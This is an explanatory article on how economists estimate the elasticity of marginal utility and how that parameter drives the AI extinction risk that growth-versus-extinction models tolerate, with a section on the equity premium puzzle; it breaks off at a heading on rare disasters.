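# Empirical estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility and how much AI risk they justify

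## What the elasticity of marginal utility measures

The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Governments use it to compare a benefit to poor households with the same benefit to rich ones, or a cost today with a gain decades away. Financial economists use it to study why stocks earn more than safe bonds. More recently, a few economists have put it into models that weigh the growth advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring against the chance that AI causes human extinction, and the results of those models depend heavily on its value.

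Utility is economists' measure of how good a situation is for a person. It has no natural unit, and only comparisons matter. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard theory ranks options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities. Marginal utility is the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar of consumption (spending on goods and services). A dollar does more for someone who lives on $10,000 a year than for someone who lives on $100,000, so marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%.

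Most work on the subject uses one formula, isoelastic utility. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the best-known paper on AI growth and extinction risk, has it in this form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), if η is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if η = 1

In these formulas, c is a person's consumption, log is the natural logarithm, and ū ("u-bar") is a constant that affects choices only when death is a possible outcome. Economists call the second line log utility. Marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, equals c^(−η) whatever ū is. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same at every level of consumption. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to 1/2 of its previous level if η is 1, to 1/4 if η is 2, and to 1/1024 if η is 10.

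"Isoelastic" means that η is the same at every level of consumption, so it can conveniently be estimated with data from any range of incomes. But this constancy is an assumption built into the formula, and nobody has tested it on people a hundred times richer than today's average. Jones writes η as γ, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), another model of AI and extinction, uses θ.

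### Risk, time and inequality

Leaving impatience aside, the standard model treats three kinds of uneven consumption alike. A coin flip may double or halve a person's consumption, consumption may alternate between double the usual level one year and half of it the next, or one of two people may have double the usual level and the other half. The model adds up u(c) over possible outcomes, dates and people, and the curvature of u is the only thing in it that penalizes unevenness of any kind.

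At η = 2, and with ū left out, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. If present consumption is 1, doubling it gives a utility of −0.5 and halving it gives −2. The average is −1.25, which is also the utility of a certain 0.80, so the coin flip is worth 80% of present consumption. At η = 1 the flip is worth exactly 100% of present consumption, even though its average payoff is 125%, because doubling and halving change the logarithm of consumption by equal amounts in opposite directions. At η = 10 the flip is worth about 54%, which is only slightly better than losing half for certain.

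Economists call the dislike of such proportional gambles relative risk aversion, and write it γ when they measure it on its own.

For choices over time, the usual measure is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, which is how much people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. In the standard model, ψ equals 1/η. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household that plans well raises the yearly growth of its consumption by a full point at η = 1, by half a point at η = 2 and by a tenth of a point at η = 10. The higher η is, the more the household wants smooth consumption, and the less it postpones consumption when the interest rate rises. Governments also use η this way when they discount future benefits. The Ramsey rule, a standard formula, sets the discount rate equal to a term for impatience plus η times the growth rate of consumption. If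 people will be 2% richer next year, an extra dollar next year is worth about 2% less than a dollar now at η = 1, and about 4% less at η = 2.

The attitude toward inequality between people is the easiest of these to ask about. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans which would make a bigger difference: $1,000 to a family with an income like their own, or $4,000 to a family with twice that income. Someone who finds the two gifts equal has an η of 2, because a dollar is then worth a quarter as much to the richer family. If it took only $2,000 to match the $1,000, η would be 1, and if it took $8,000, η would be 3.

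A person may not give the same number each time. A freelance musician may accept an income that varies widely from year to year and still refuse to bet a year's income on a coin toss. The standard model cannot represent these preferences because it uses a single curve, which makes η = γ = 1/ψ an assumption rather than an empirical finding. In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model of preferences in which γ and ψ are separate numbers, and it is now common in finance.

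The evidence is against using a single number for attitudes to risk, unevenness over time and inequality. *Siblings, not triplets* (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that these three attitudes were only weakly correlated. Kimball and colleagues found median values from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the kind of choice, with choices over time at the low end. Respondents' answers about time were also almost uncorrelated with their other answers. The sample was small, 278 people in 2005, and the choices were hypothetical, so the gaps between the medians are more reliable than their exact values.

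Official practice also varies. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses a value of 1 for comparisons across time and 1.3 for comparisons between people. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommend 1.25 for both, largely for simplicity. They also argue that the welfare function behind the Ramsey rule is best read as a social planner's objective rather than a typical household's preferences, a reading they trace to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper. If they are right, η in public policy is partly an ethical judgment about how much more a dollar should count for a poor generation than for a rich one, which data on how households save or invest can inform but not settle.

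Estimates of risk aversion also depend on the quantity at stake, as Meyer and Meyer stress in *Measuring Risk Aversion*. They attribute much of the spread in published estimates to studies that measured gambles over different quantities. Suppose someone pays for half of their consumption out of wages and half out of savings. Losing 10% of the savings reduces this person's consumption by only 5%. If η over consumption is 2, a researcher who infers risk aversion over savings from how the person invests will get 1. Both figures are correct, but the η in the formula is the one over consumption.

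Using a single number is a stronger assumption than usual when the risk is extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that in their formula the same parameter sets both a person's preference for smooth consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that it is not obvious how the two are related.

### Why utility has a ceiling when η is above 1

Counting doublings of consumption shows how η affects the value of very large gains. Suppose present consumption is 1. With log utility (η = 1), each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, so the total gain has no limit. At η = 2, the first doubling adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, so the total gain always stays below 1. In general, each doubling adds 2^(1−η) times as much as the one before it. The additions therefore grow when η is below 1. When η is above 1, they shrink and utility approaches a ceiling, which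 is ū in Jones's formula.

Economists call utility bounded when η is greater than 1 and unbounded when η is 1 or less, which includes log utility (η = 1). Some models of runaway AI growth allow infinite consumption, which would give infinite utility if η is 1 or less but only finite utility if η is greater than 1.

For large but finite gains in consumption, the added utility falls gradually as η rises past 1. Let one unit of utility be what a year's present consumption would be worth if every dollar counted as much as the last one. A 50-fold rise in consumption, roughly the gap Jones gives between living standards in the United States and in the least developed countries, then adds about 3.9 units at η = 1, about 3.2 at η = 1.1, and 0.98 at η = 2. An η of 1.1 does imply a ceiling on utility, but consumption would have to rise about a thousandfold to get halfway there from its present level,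 compared with a doubling at η = 2.

### What life itself is worth

The constant ū doesn't affect choices in which everybody survives, because it appears in the utility of every option and cancels when a person compares them. It matters when a choice involves death, because the dead do not receive it. Jones sets the utility of death at zero as a normalization, so living must have positive utility to be better than death. But at η = 2 the consumption term is −1/c, which is negative at any level of consumption, so without ū the formula would rank death above every possible life. Adding a large enough ū makes the utility of living positive, and the size of ū determines how good life is compared with not existing.

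Economists estimate ū from what people pay for safety. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

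Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 more years to live, which makes a year of life worth around $250,000. He divides this by average consumption of around $40,000 a year to get the value of a year of life, v, of about 6 years of consumption. His VSL is on the low side of official figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated each year, gives a value of $13.2 million for 2023, which would raise v to about 8.

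In symbols, v = u(c)/(c × u′(c)), where u′(c) is marginal utility. With present consumption as the unit, v is simply today's utility, so today's utility is 6 whatever η is. The formula then gives these values:

| η | ū | Highest utility that consumption can buy (today = 6) | Yearly consumption at which utility is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | no limit | about $100 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | about $5,700 |
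| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | about $11,100 |

The higher values of η give implausible results in the last column. At η = 2, the utility curve implies that a life on less than $5,700 a year is worse than no life at all, yet more than a billion people live on less than that and go to great lengths to stay alive. Jones fits the curve only at the average American's consumption. The curve is hard to believe well below that level, and there is nobody to check it against well above it, where AI growth would take people.

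Growiec and Prettner choose the zero point directly, by giving life at a subsistence minimum of consumption the same utility as death. At η = 2, someone consuming ten times that minimum has 90% of all the utility that consumption could provide. In Jones's version, the average American has six-sevenths of it, or 86%. The two methods anchor the value of life differently, but under both, further growth can add little utility at η = 2.

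The range from 1 to 2 matters for AI because it greatly affects how much risk is worth taking. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The total extinction risk worth taking is then about 33% if η = 1 but only 4% if η = 2.

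## How growth-versus-extinction models turn the number into a tolerated risk

The figures of 33% and 4% come from a simple model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024; working paper 2023), in which the only decision is how long to use a dangerous AI. A social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who maximizes everyone's total expected utility, makes that decision. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity has a probability δ (delta) of going extinct each year. Switching the AI off ends both the growth and the danger. To simplify the math, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at the start. The planner chooses the number of years of use, T, and humanity either goes extinct at once or survives with the higher consumption forever.

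### How long to use a dangerous AI

After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is that probability times the value of the survivors' lives:

W = e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ

N is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the planner discounts future utility. Both only scale the total up or down, so neither affects the best T. Running the AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c) through growth and loses it at the rate δ × u(c) through extinction risk. The planner continues until the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the stopping condition:

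v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, which starts at about six times a year's consumption. In Jones's example of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, one more year of use gives people a gain worth 10% of their consumption but exposes them to a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption, an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

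How much consumption must grow before v reaches 10 depends on η. With present consumption set to 1, log utility gives v = 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At η = 2, v = 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise only 57%.

| η | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

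If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never turns the AI on, because the expected loss is 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%. Jones sets v at 6 today for every η, so in this model η affects how far the planner goes after starting but not whether to start.

Jones describes the two risk levels as "completely made up", but the gap between log utility (η = 1) and η = 2 persists at other levels. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the condition gives 140 years of use and a 50% chance of extinction with log utility, but 11 years and 5% at η = 2. As the yearly risk shrinks toward zero, the total risk the planner accepts approaches 63% with log utility. At η = 2 it never exceeds about 5.4%, however small the yearly risk and however fast the growth.

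The results also depend on the starting value of life. With v = 8, which the US Department of Transportation's figure implies, log utility gives 20 years of AI use and an 18% extinction risk, rather than 40 years and 33%. At η = 2, AI use lasts two years and the risk is 2%.

The risk that the condition allows also differs between rich and poor people, and η determines by how much. At η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start using the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse anything above 0.8%. With log utility, the two limits are much closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Economists can measure how steeply the value of life rises with income, which provides one check on η.

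The simple model leaves out ordinary economic growth, which biases it in favor of using AI. If the economy grows by 2% a year after the planner switches the AI off, and the planner discounts the future at 2%, survival is worth more because the survivors' descendants will be richer even without AI. At a yearly risk of 1%, a planner with log utility then runs the AI for 30 years and accepts a 26% total risk of extinction. With η = 2, the planner never turns the AI on.

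### A permanent choice

Jones includes ordinary growth in a second model, where the choice is to adopt AI fully or not at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With AI, it grows by 10% a year forever, but everyone may die at the moment of adoption. The model produces a risk cutoff, δ*, which is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile.

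To find it, Jones adds up everyone's utility over all future years. Let b be the birth rate and m the yearly death rate, so that the population grows at the rate b − m. The effective discount rate is then r = ρ − b + m, which is 2% in the main example. With present consumption and population both set to 1 and η above 1, total welfare is

U = ū/r − 1/[(η − 1) × (r + (η − 1)g)]

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were already at the ceiling of utility, ū. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which is smaller when growth is faster. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the cutoff is

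δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

At η = 2 the ceiling is 7, and the first term is 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall is 25 without AI and 8.3 with it, so welfare is 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it. The gain justifies at most a 4.9% risk of losing everything.

Jones also considers the most extreme gain possible, a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. At η = 2 utility has an upper bound, so this gain only closes the remaining gap to that bound, raising welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

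| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For infinite consumption the formula splits into two factors:

δ* = 1/[1 + (η − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (η − 1)g₀/r]

Here g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor is the fraction of the highest possible utility that people do not yet have. The second is the fraction of this gap that ordinary growth would not close, after discounting. At η = 2, the first is one-seventh and the second is one-half, so AI can add at most one-fourteenth of the highest possible welfare, which is the 7.1%.

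At an η of 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so a planner maximizing expected utility would accept even a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance at it over a certain but finite future. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. But the conclusion's lack of appeal isn't evidence of η's actual value, and raising η slightly above 1 doesn't remove the problem. In exchange for infinite consumption, the planner would still accept an extinction risk of up to 93% at η = 1.01 and about 57% at η = 1.1.

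How much growth forecasts matter also depends on η. If AI raises growth to 30% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff rises from 36% to 67% with log utility (η = 1), but only from 4.9% to 6.3% at η = 2. Two people who agree on η = 2 can therefore disagree widely about how much richer AI would make the world and still accept nearly the same level of risk.

### When AI also saves lives

The last two columns of the table show an exception. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoffs at η = 2 and η = 3 rise from a few percent to between 25% and 30%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, while extra consumption adds much less when η is high because its marginal utility falls quickly.

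If AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the choice of η would barely change the cutoff, which would be about 28%, 26% and 25% at η = 1, 2 and 3. When consumption hardly matters, the cutoff depends on how much AI lengthens the discounted future. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which lengthens that future from 50 years to about 67. A 25% risk of extinction would bring the expected value back down to 50 years, so the cutoff is about 25%.

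Lower discounting then pushes the cutoffs in opposite directions. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% in the main example to −0.45%, which gives the future much more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at η = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at η = 3. It falls because a patient planner has more to lose, and ordinary growth will bring people close to the ceiling of utility anyway. This cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero.

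If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff to about 91% at both values. The discounted future is then about 180 years long without AI and 2,000 years with it, so the planner would accept a very high risk of extinction to get the longer future.

With log utility and 10% growth, a more patient planner accepts more AI risk even if mortality stays the same. The cutoff is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.10 + 6r), which rises from 36% when r is 2% toward 80% as r approaches zero. Because log utility has no upper bound, the difference between 2% and 10% growth becomes more valuable the further ahead the planner looks.

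The mortality result depends on how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and part of the benefit comes from people who would otherwise never have existed. He answers this with an example in which the number of births each year is fixed, there is no discounting, and AI doubles the length of each life. The population still ends up twice as large, so a planner who adds up utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

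In Jones's model, the certain death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people regard the second as worse. If they are right, the model's risk cutoffs are too high.

Jones also mentions that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, but does not model this. The second model can be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that the planner delays adoption by a year, during which the economy grows by 2%, and that the extinction risk is small to begin with. Under the 10% growth scenario, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points at η = 1, 0.2 points at η = 2 or 0.1 points at η = 3. If AI would also halve mortality, more people die during the delay, and the required reductions rise to about 1.1, 0.65 and 0.6 points.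 A higher η lowers the required reduction in both cases, but by a much smaller proportion when AI saves lives.

### How the zero point changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question with faster growth and reach far more cautious conclusions. In the main example of their 2026 revision, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and any extinction happens as soon as AI takes control. The planner tolerates a 45% risk at η = 1, but only 0.28% at η = 1.5, their preferred value, and about 0.001% at η = 2.

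Most of this dependence on η, which looks even stronger than in Jones's model, comes from the level of consumption at which life is assumed to be worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set that level at subsistence and do not adjust the result to fit what people pay for safety. Their published risks imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, as if an American could subsist on roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth 11 years of consumption at η = 1, about 430 years at η = 1.5 and about 47,000 years at η = 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, η = 1.5 puts the value of a year of life at $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from official figures.

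Replacing their zero point with Jones's v of 6, and keeping everything else, gives these results:

| η | Risk tolerated in the published model | Risk tolerated if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The tolerated risk still falls steeply as η rises, but it is close to zero at η = 1.5 only if the model assumes a value of life far above what people's behavior supports. Comparing models by η alone is therefore misleading, because the same η can produce a tolerated risk of 0.28% or 16%.

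Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but comes later. With the same growth and discount rate, the planner accepts AI if extinction is at least 42 years away at η = 1, 196 years at η = 1.5 and 379 years at η = 2. With v = 6, the figure for η = 1.5 would be about 63 years. These periods can be so short because, at a discount rate of 3% a year, utility a century from now counts for only a twentieth of utility today.

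Their results on patience agree with Jones's formula. With log utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 88%. At η = 1.5 the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%.

A planner who tolerates a risk may still give up a lot to remove it. With log utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner would rather take a 45% risk of extinction than live without AI. Yet if AI were certain to arrive, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. The choices differ because the alternative to dangerous AI is no AI in the first case and safe AI in the second.

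### Spending on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers the second kind of choice, in which AI development goes ahead regardless and people decide how much of their income to spend on making it safer. The basic argument doesn't depend on a utility function. At $10 million per life, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, this amounts to 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

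The full model has a single period, 10 years long in the main example, with a possible extinction at the end. People spend a share s of income on safety, and more spending lowers the risk. They should continue until the utility lost by giving up another dollar equals the reduction in risk it buys times the value of their remaining lives. Jones rewrites this condition as

s/(1 − s) = responsiveness of risk to spending × remaining risk × value of remaining life

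Responsiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption. This is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000, a more recent figure than the one in the earlier paper. If responsiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying them by 180 gives 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of GDP would be justified.

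In the main example, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade. This assumes that people care only about themselves and not about future generations. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5%.

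Jones fixes η at 2 throughout. Solving the same equation gives 18% of GDP at η = 1, 14.2% at η = 3, and about 8% even at η = 10. As η rises from 1 to 3, the risk cutoff for 10% growth falls from 36% to 1.9%.

The spending result depends much less on η than the deployment results do because it uses the utility curve only near today's consumption. Spending 16% of income lowers consumption to 84% of its present level, whereas the deployment models depend on the value of consumption many times higher than anyone's today. Jones also takes the value of life directly from official figures rather than deriving it from the curve. η doesn't affect whether to spend anything at all, which depends only on the size of the risk, how well spending works and the value of life in today's dollars. It matters after the first dollar because each dollar given up reduces utility by more than the last. A higher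 η therefore slightly reduces spending, whereas in the deployment models it makes the planner more cautious.

This independence comes partly from holding the value of future life at today's level. If AI makes people much richer, their future lives are worth more to them, by an amount that depends on η. At η = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life in today's dollars by only a sixth, while with log utility that value can rise without limit. A low η would then justify more spending on safety as well as more risk in deploying AI.

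The other inputs matter more than η. Halving either the value of life or the initial risk lowers optimal spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, optimal spending averages 8.1%, but it is zero in about a third of the draws, mostly those in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Someone can therefore reject the recommendation without taking a position on η, by arguing that safety research does not work well enough.

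### Growth that pays for safety

If people spend more on safety as they get richer, a high η can make growth look safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world in which dangerous technology already exists. Technology advances by a fixed percentage each year, which raises both potential consumption and the hazard rate, the yearly probability of catastrophe. A planner can lower the hazard rate by giving up some potential consumption, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection.

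On the best path, the utility lost by giving up 1% of consumption equals the benefit from the added safety. The loss is proportional to c^(1−η), and the benefit is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilization's future. If η is above 1, c^(1−η) shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate must shrink too. In the long run it falls by a constant percentage a year, so the risks of all future years add up to a finite total and humanity could survive indefinitely.

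Long-run survival is possible in this model only if η is above 1. If η is 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. These risks add up without limit, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If η is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level, which also makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with η = 1.5 and with growth and discount rates of 2% a year. In their example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

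The threshold at η = 1 is sharp only over an infinite future. With the example's other inputs unchanged, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.1% a year at η = 1.1, 0.4% at η = 1.5 and 0.7% at η = 2. A value just above 1 allows survival in principle, but the hazard rate falls so slowly that the result would be hard to distinguish from log utility (η = 1) for centuries.

A high η is a reason to refuse AI in Jones's model, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it is why a richer world becomes safe. Jones assumes that a world without AI carries no risk of extinction, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, standing still means living with the existing danger forever, which eventually ends in catastrophe. Their optimism also requires governments to follow the planner's advice and give up more consumption as people get richer. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025),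 they argue that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk.

### Models that leave η out

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts years of life instead of putting a value on extra consumption, and considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

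The result is an extreme version of Jones's mortality exception and does not depend on η over consumption. But η could enter unnoticed when Bostrom varies the quality of life before and after superintelligence, for instance by making later life twice as good. With v = 6 today, higher consumption alone could double the utility of a year of life only if η is below about 1.17. At η = 2, it could add at most a sixth, which would raise the 33% limit to 43%. Better health or new kinds of experience might improve life by more than that, but they are not consumption gains in these models.

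Bostrom also uses utility functions that are concave in quality-adjusted life years, so that each additional year counts for less than the one before. Estimates of η from consumption do not measure this curvature over length of life. If the value of a life rose with the square root of its length, and the 40 and 1,400 years were certain, the 97% limit would fall to about 83%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) leaves the comparison between wealth and survival to the regulator. It studies rules that cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and limit how long AI development may be delayed. In its main scenario, which uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. One policy, which puts safety research first and then resumes the original pace of development, lowers this to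 8%. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Gan does use a curved function for services, whose monthly value rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, adjusted for quality. The curve affects the estimate of 13% but not the risk of 8%, and Gan reports both without converting one into the other. Gan can therefore compare policies without choosing η, but cannot determine whether an 8% risk is worth taking. If loss of control means extinction and success means 10% growth, that risk is worth taking in Jones's second model with log utility, but not at η = 2.

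## Stock returns and the equity premium puzzle

Choosing between log utility and η = 2 requires evidence about how people behave when something is at stake, and the stock market provides more than a century of it. Stocks are riskier than short-term government debt and have had much higher average returns. The difference is called the equity premium. If investors demand this premium as compensation for risk, we should be able to infer from its size how risk-averse they are, which in the standard model is also measured by η. Estimates from this method range from about 3 to more than 100, depending mostly on which risks the economist assumes investors face.

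### How the premium depends on risk aversion

The price of an asset depends on when it pays as well as how much it pays. Fire insurance has a very uncertain payoff and loses money on average, but people buy it because it pays when they are poor and an extra dollar is worth a lot to them. Stocks, by contrast, tend to fall in recessions, when people most need the money, so investors hold them only if the average return is high enough to compensate.

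The Euler equation makes this exact. It is the condition that a household planning well cannot gain by moving a dollar of consumption between dates or assets. Suppose a household consumes one dollar less today and buys an asset that returns R dollars next year. It gives up today's marginal utility and expects to gain R times next year's marginal utility, multiplied by a factor β (beta) that is slightly below 1 because people are impatient. If the household has planned well, the two are equal. With isoelastic utility, and with x standing for next year's consumption divided by this year's, the condition is

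1 = β × E[x^(−γ) × R]

where E means the expected value. The condition holds both for stocks and for a safe asset. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[x^(−γ) × (stock return − safe return)] = 0

When consumption changes little from year to year, x^(−γ) is close to 1 − γ × (growth of consumption). Putting this into the last equation and rearranging gives the covariance formula:

equity premium ≈ γ × covariance of consumption growth with stock returns

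The covariance is the correlation of the two series times their standard deviations, so it is large when both vary a lot and move together. Economists can estimate γ by dividing the measured premium by the measured covariance.

### Mehra and Prescott's calculation

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, applied this reasoning to US data for 1889–1978. After inflation, stocks returned 6.98% a year on average and short-term safe debt returned 0.80%, a premium of 6.18%. Consumption per person grew by 1.83% a year with a standard deviation of only 3.57%, so in a typical bad year it fell by a percent or two.

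In their model, a share of stock is a claim on everything the economy produces, and people consume all of it. Stock returns therefore move one for one with consumption growth, so the covariance between them equals the variance of consumption growth, about 0.00125. At γ = 2, the formula gives a premium of 0.25%. Mehra and Prescott's later review, *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (2003), calculates that matching the observed premium takes a γ of about 48.

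Few people are nearly as cautious as a γ of 48 implies. Someone with that γ would give up 8.7% of their consumption to avoid a coin flip that raises or lowers it by 10%, while someone with a γ of 2 would give up 1%.

Actual stock returns are far more volatile than those in the model, with a standard deviation of about 17%. If they were perfectly correlated with consumption, a γ of about 10 would be enough to explain the equity premium. But the correlation is weak, and the high volatility of stocks does not by itself explain their return.

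The figure of 48 is also imprecise. The premium has a standard error of 1.76 percentage points, and two standard errors either way give a γ anywhere from about 20 to 75. The estimate is even more sensitive to the volatility of growth. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) used a standard deviation of 2% for growth, typical of rich countries since 1954, and found that a premium of 7% would require a γ of 175. This is more than three times as high, mainly because growth was less volatile, though there is no reason to think that people had become more risk-averse.

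Mehra and Prescott took γ from other evidence and asked how much of the premium it could explain, rather than proposing 48 as an estimate. Earlier studies of investors' portfolios, farmers' decisions, saving and business cycles had mostly put γ between 1 and 2, but they allowed values up to 10 to be generous. They also required a safe interest rate between 0 and 4%. The largest premium they could produce within those limits was 0.35%. They then tried different growth rates, rarer but larger swings in consumption, and companies that committed 90% of expected output before shareholders received anything. No change raised the premium by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

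Other countries have had large premiums too. The 2003 review gives 4.6% for Britain after the Second World War, 6.6% for Germany in 1978–1997 and 3.3% for Japan in 1970–1999.

### The risk-free rate puzzle

The limit on the safe rate did more to hold down Mehra and Prescott's premium than the cap of 10 on γ. In the standard model, where a single number describes attitudes to both risk and time, the safe rate follows from

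log of safe return = −log β + γ × average growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, with γ in place of η. People who expect to be richer want to borrow, but they cannot all borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until they no longer want to. The third term reflects precautionary saving, which lowers the rate because people who fear a bad year want safe assets.

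At γ = 10 and β = 0.99, the formula gives a safe rate of 12.7%, but the actual rate was under 1%. It gives an equity premium of 1.4%, less than a quarter of the premium stocks actually earned. Keeping the safe rate below 4% requires a γ of no more than about 2.5, even if people have no impatience.

Precautionary saving grows with the square of γ, so at very high values it outweighs the effect of expected growth and the safe rate falls again. A γ of 48 can therefore fit both returns, but only if β is 0.55, which means that people value next year's utility at little more than half of this year's. The fit is also extremely sensitive to expected growth, since an extra percentage point would raise the safe rate by about 48 points. South Korea grew much faster than the United States in the 1980s, but its real interest rates were not appreciably higher.

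Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, tested whether the puzzle came from using one parameter for both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption between dates. He used separate parameters, γ for the first and ψ for the second. With γ = 45 and ψ = 0.1, the model gave a premium of 5.7% and a safe rate of 0.85%, close to the data. Separating the parameters therefore lets the model fit both returns at once, but γ still has to be as high as before. With γ = 1 and the same ψ, the premium was 0.45% and the safe rate was between 20% and 25%.

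Weil concluded that there are two puzzles: the premium is too high for only moderately risk-averse people, and the safe rate is too low for people who dislike uneven consumption over time. He also showed that if growth in one year does not help predict growth in the next, the premium depends on γ and not on ψ, so even a perfect reading of the premium would measure only risk aversion.

### Rare disasters

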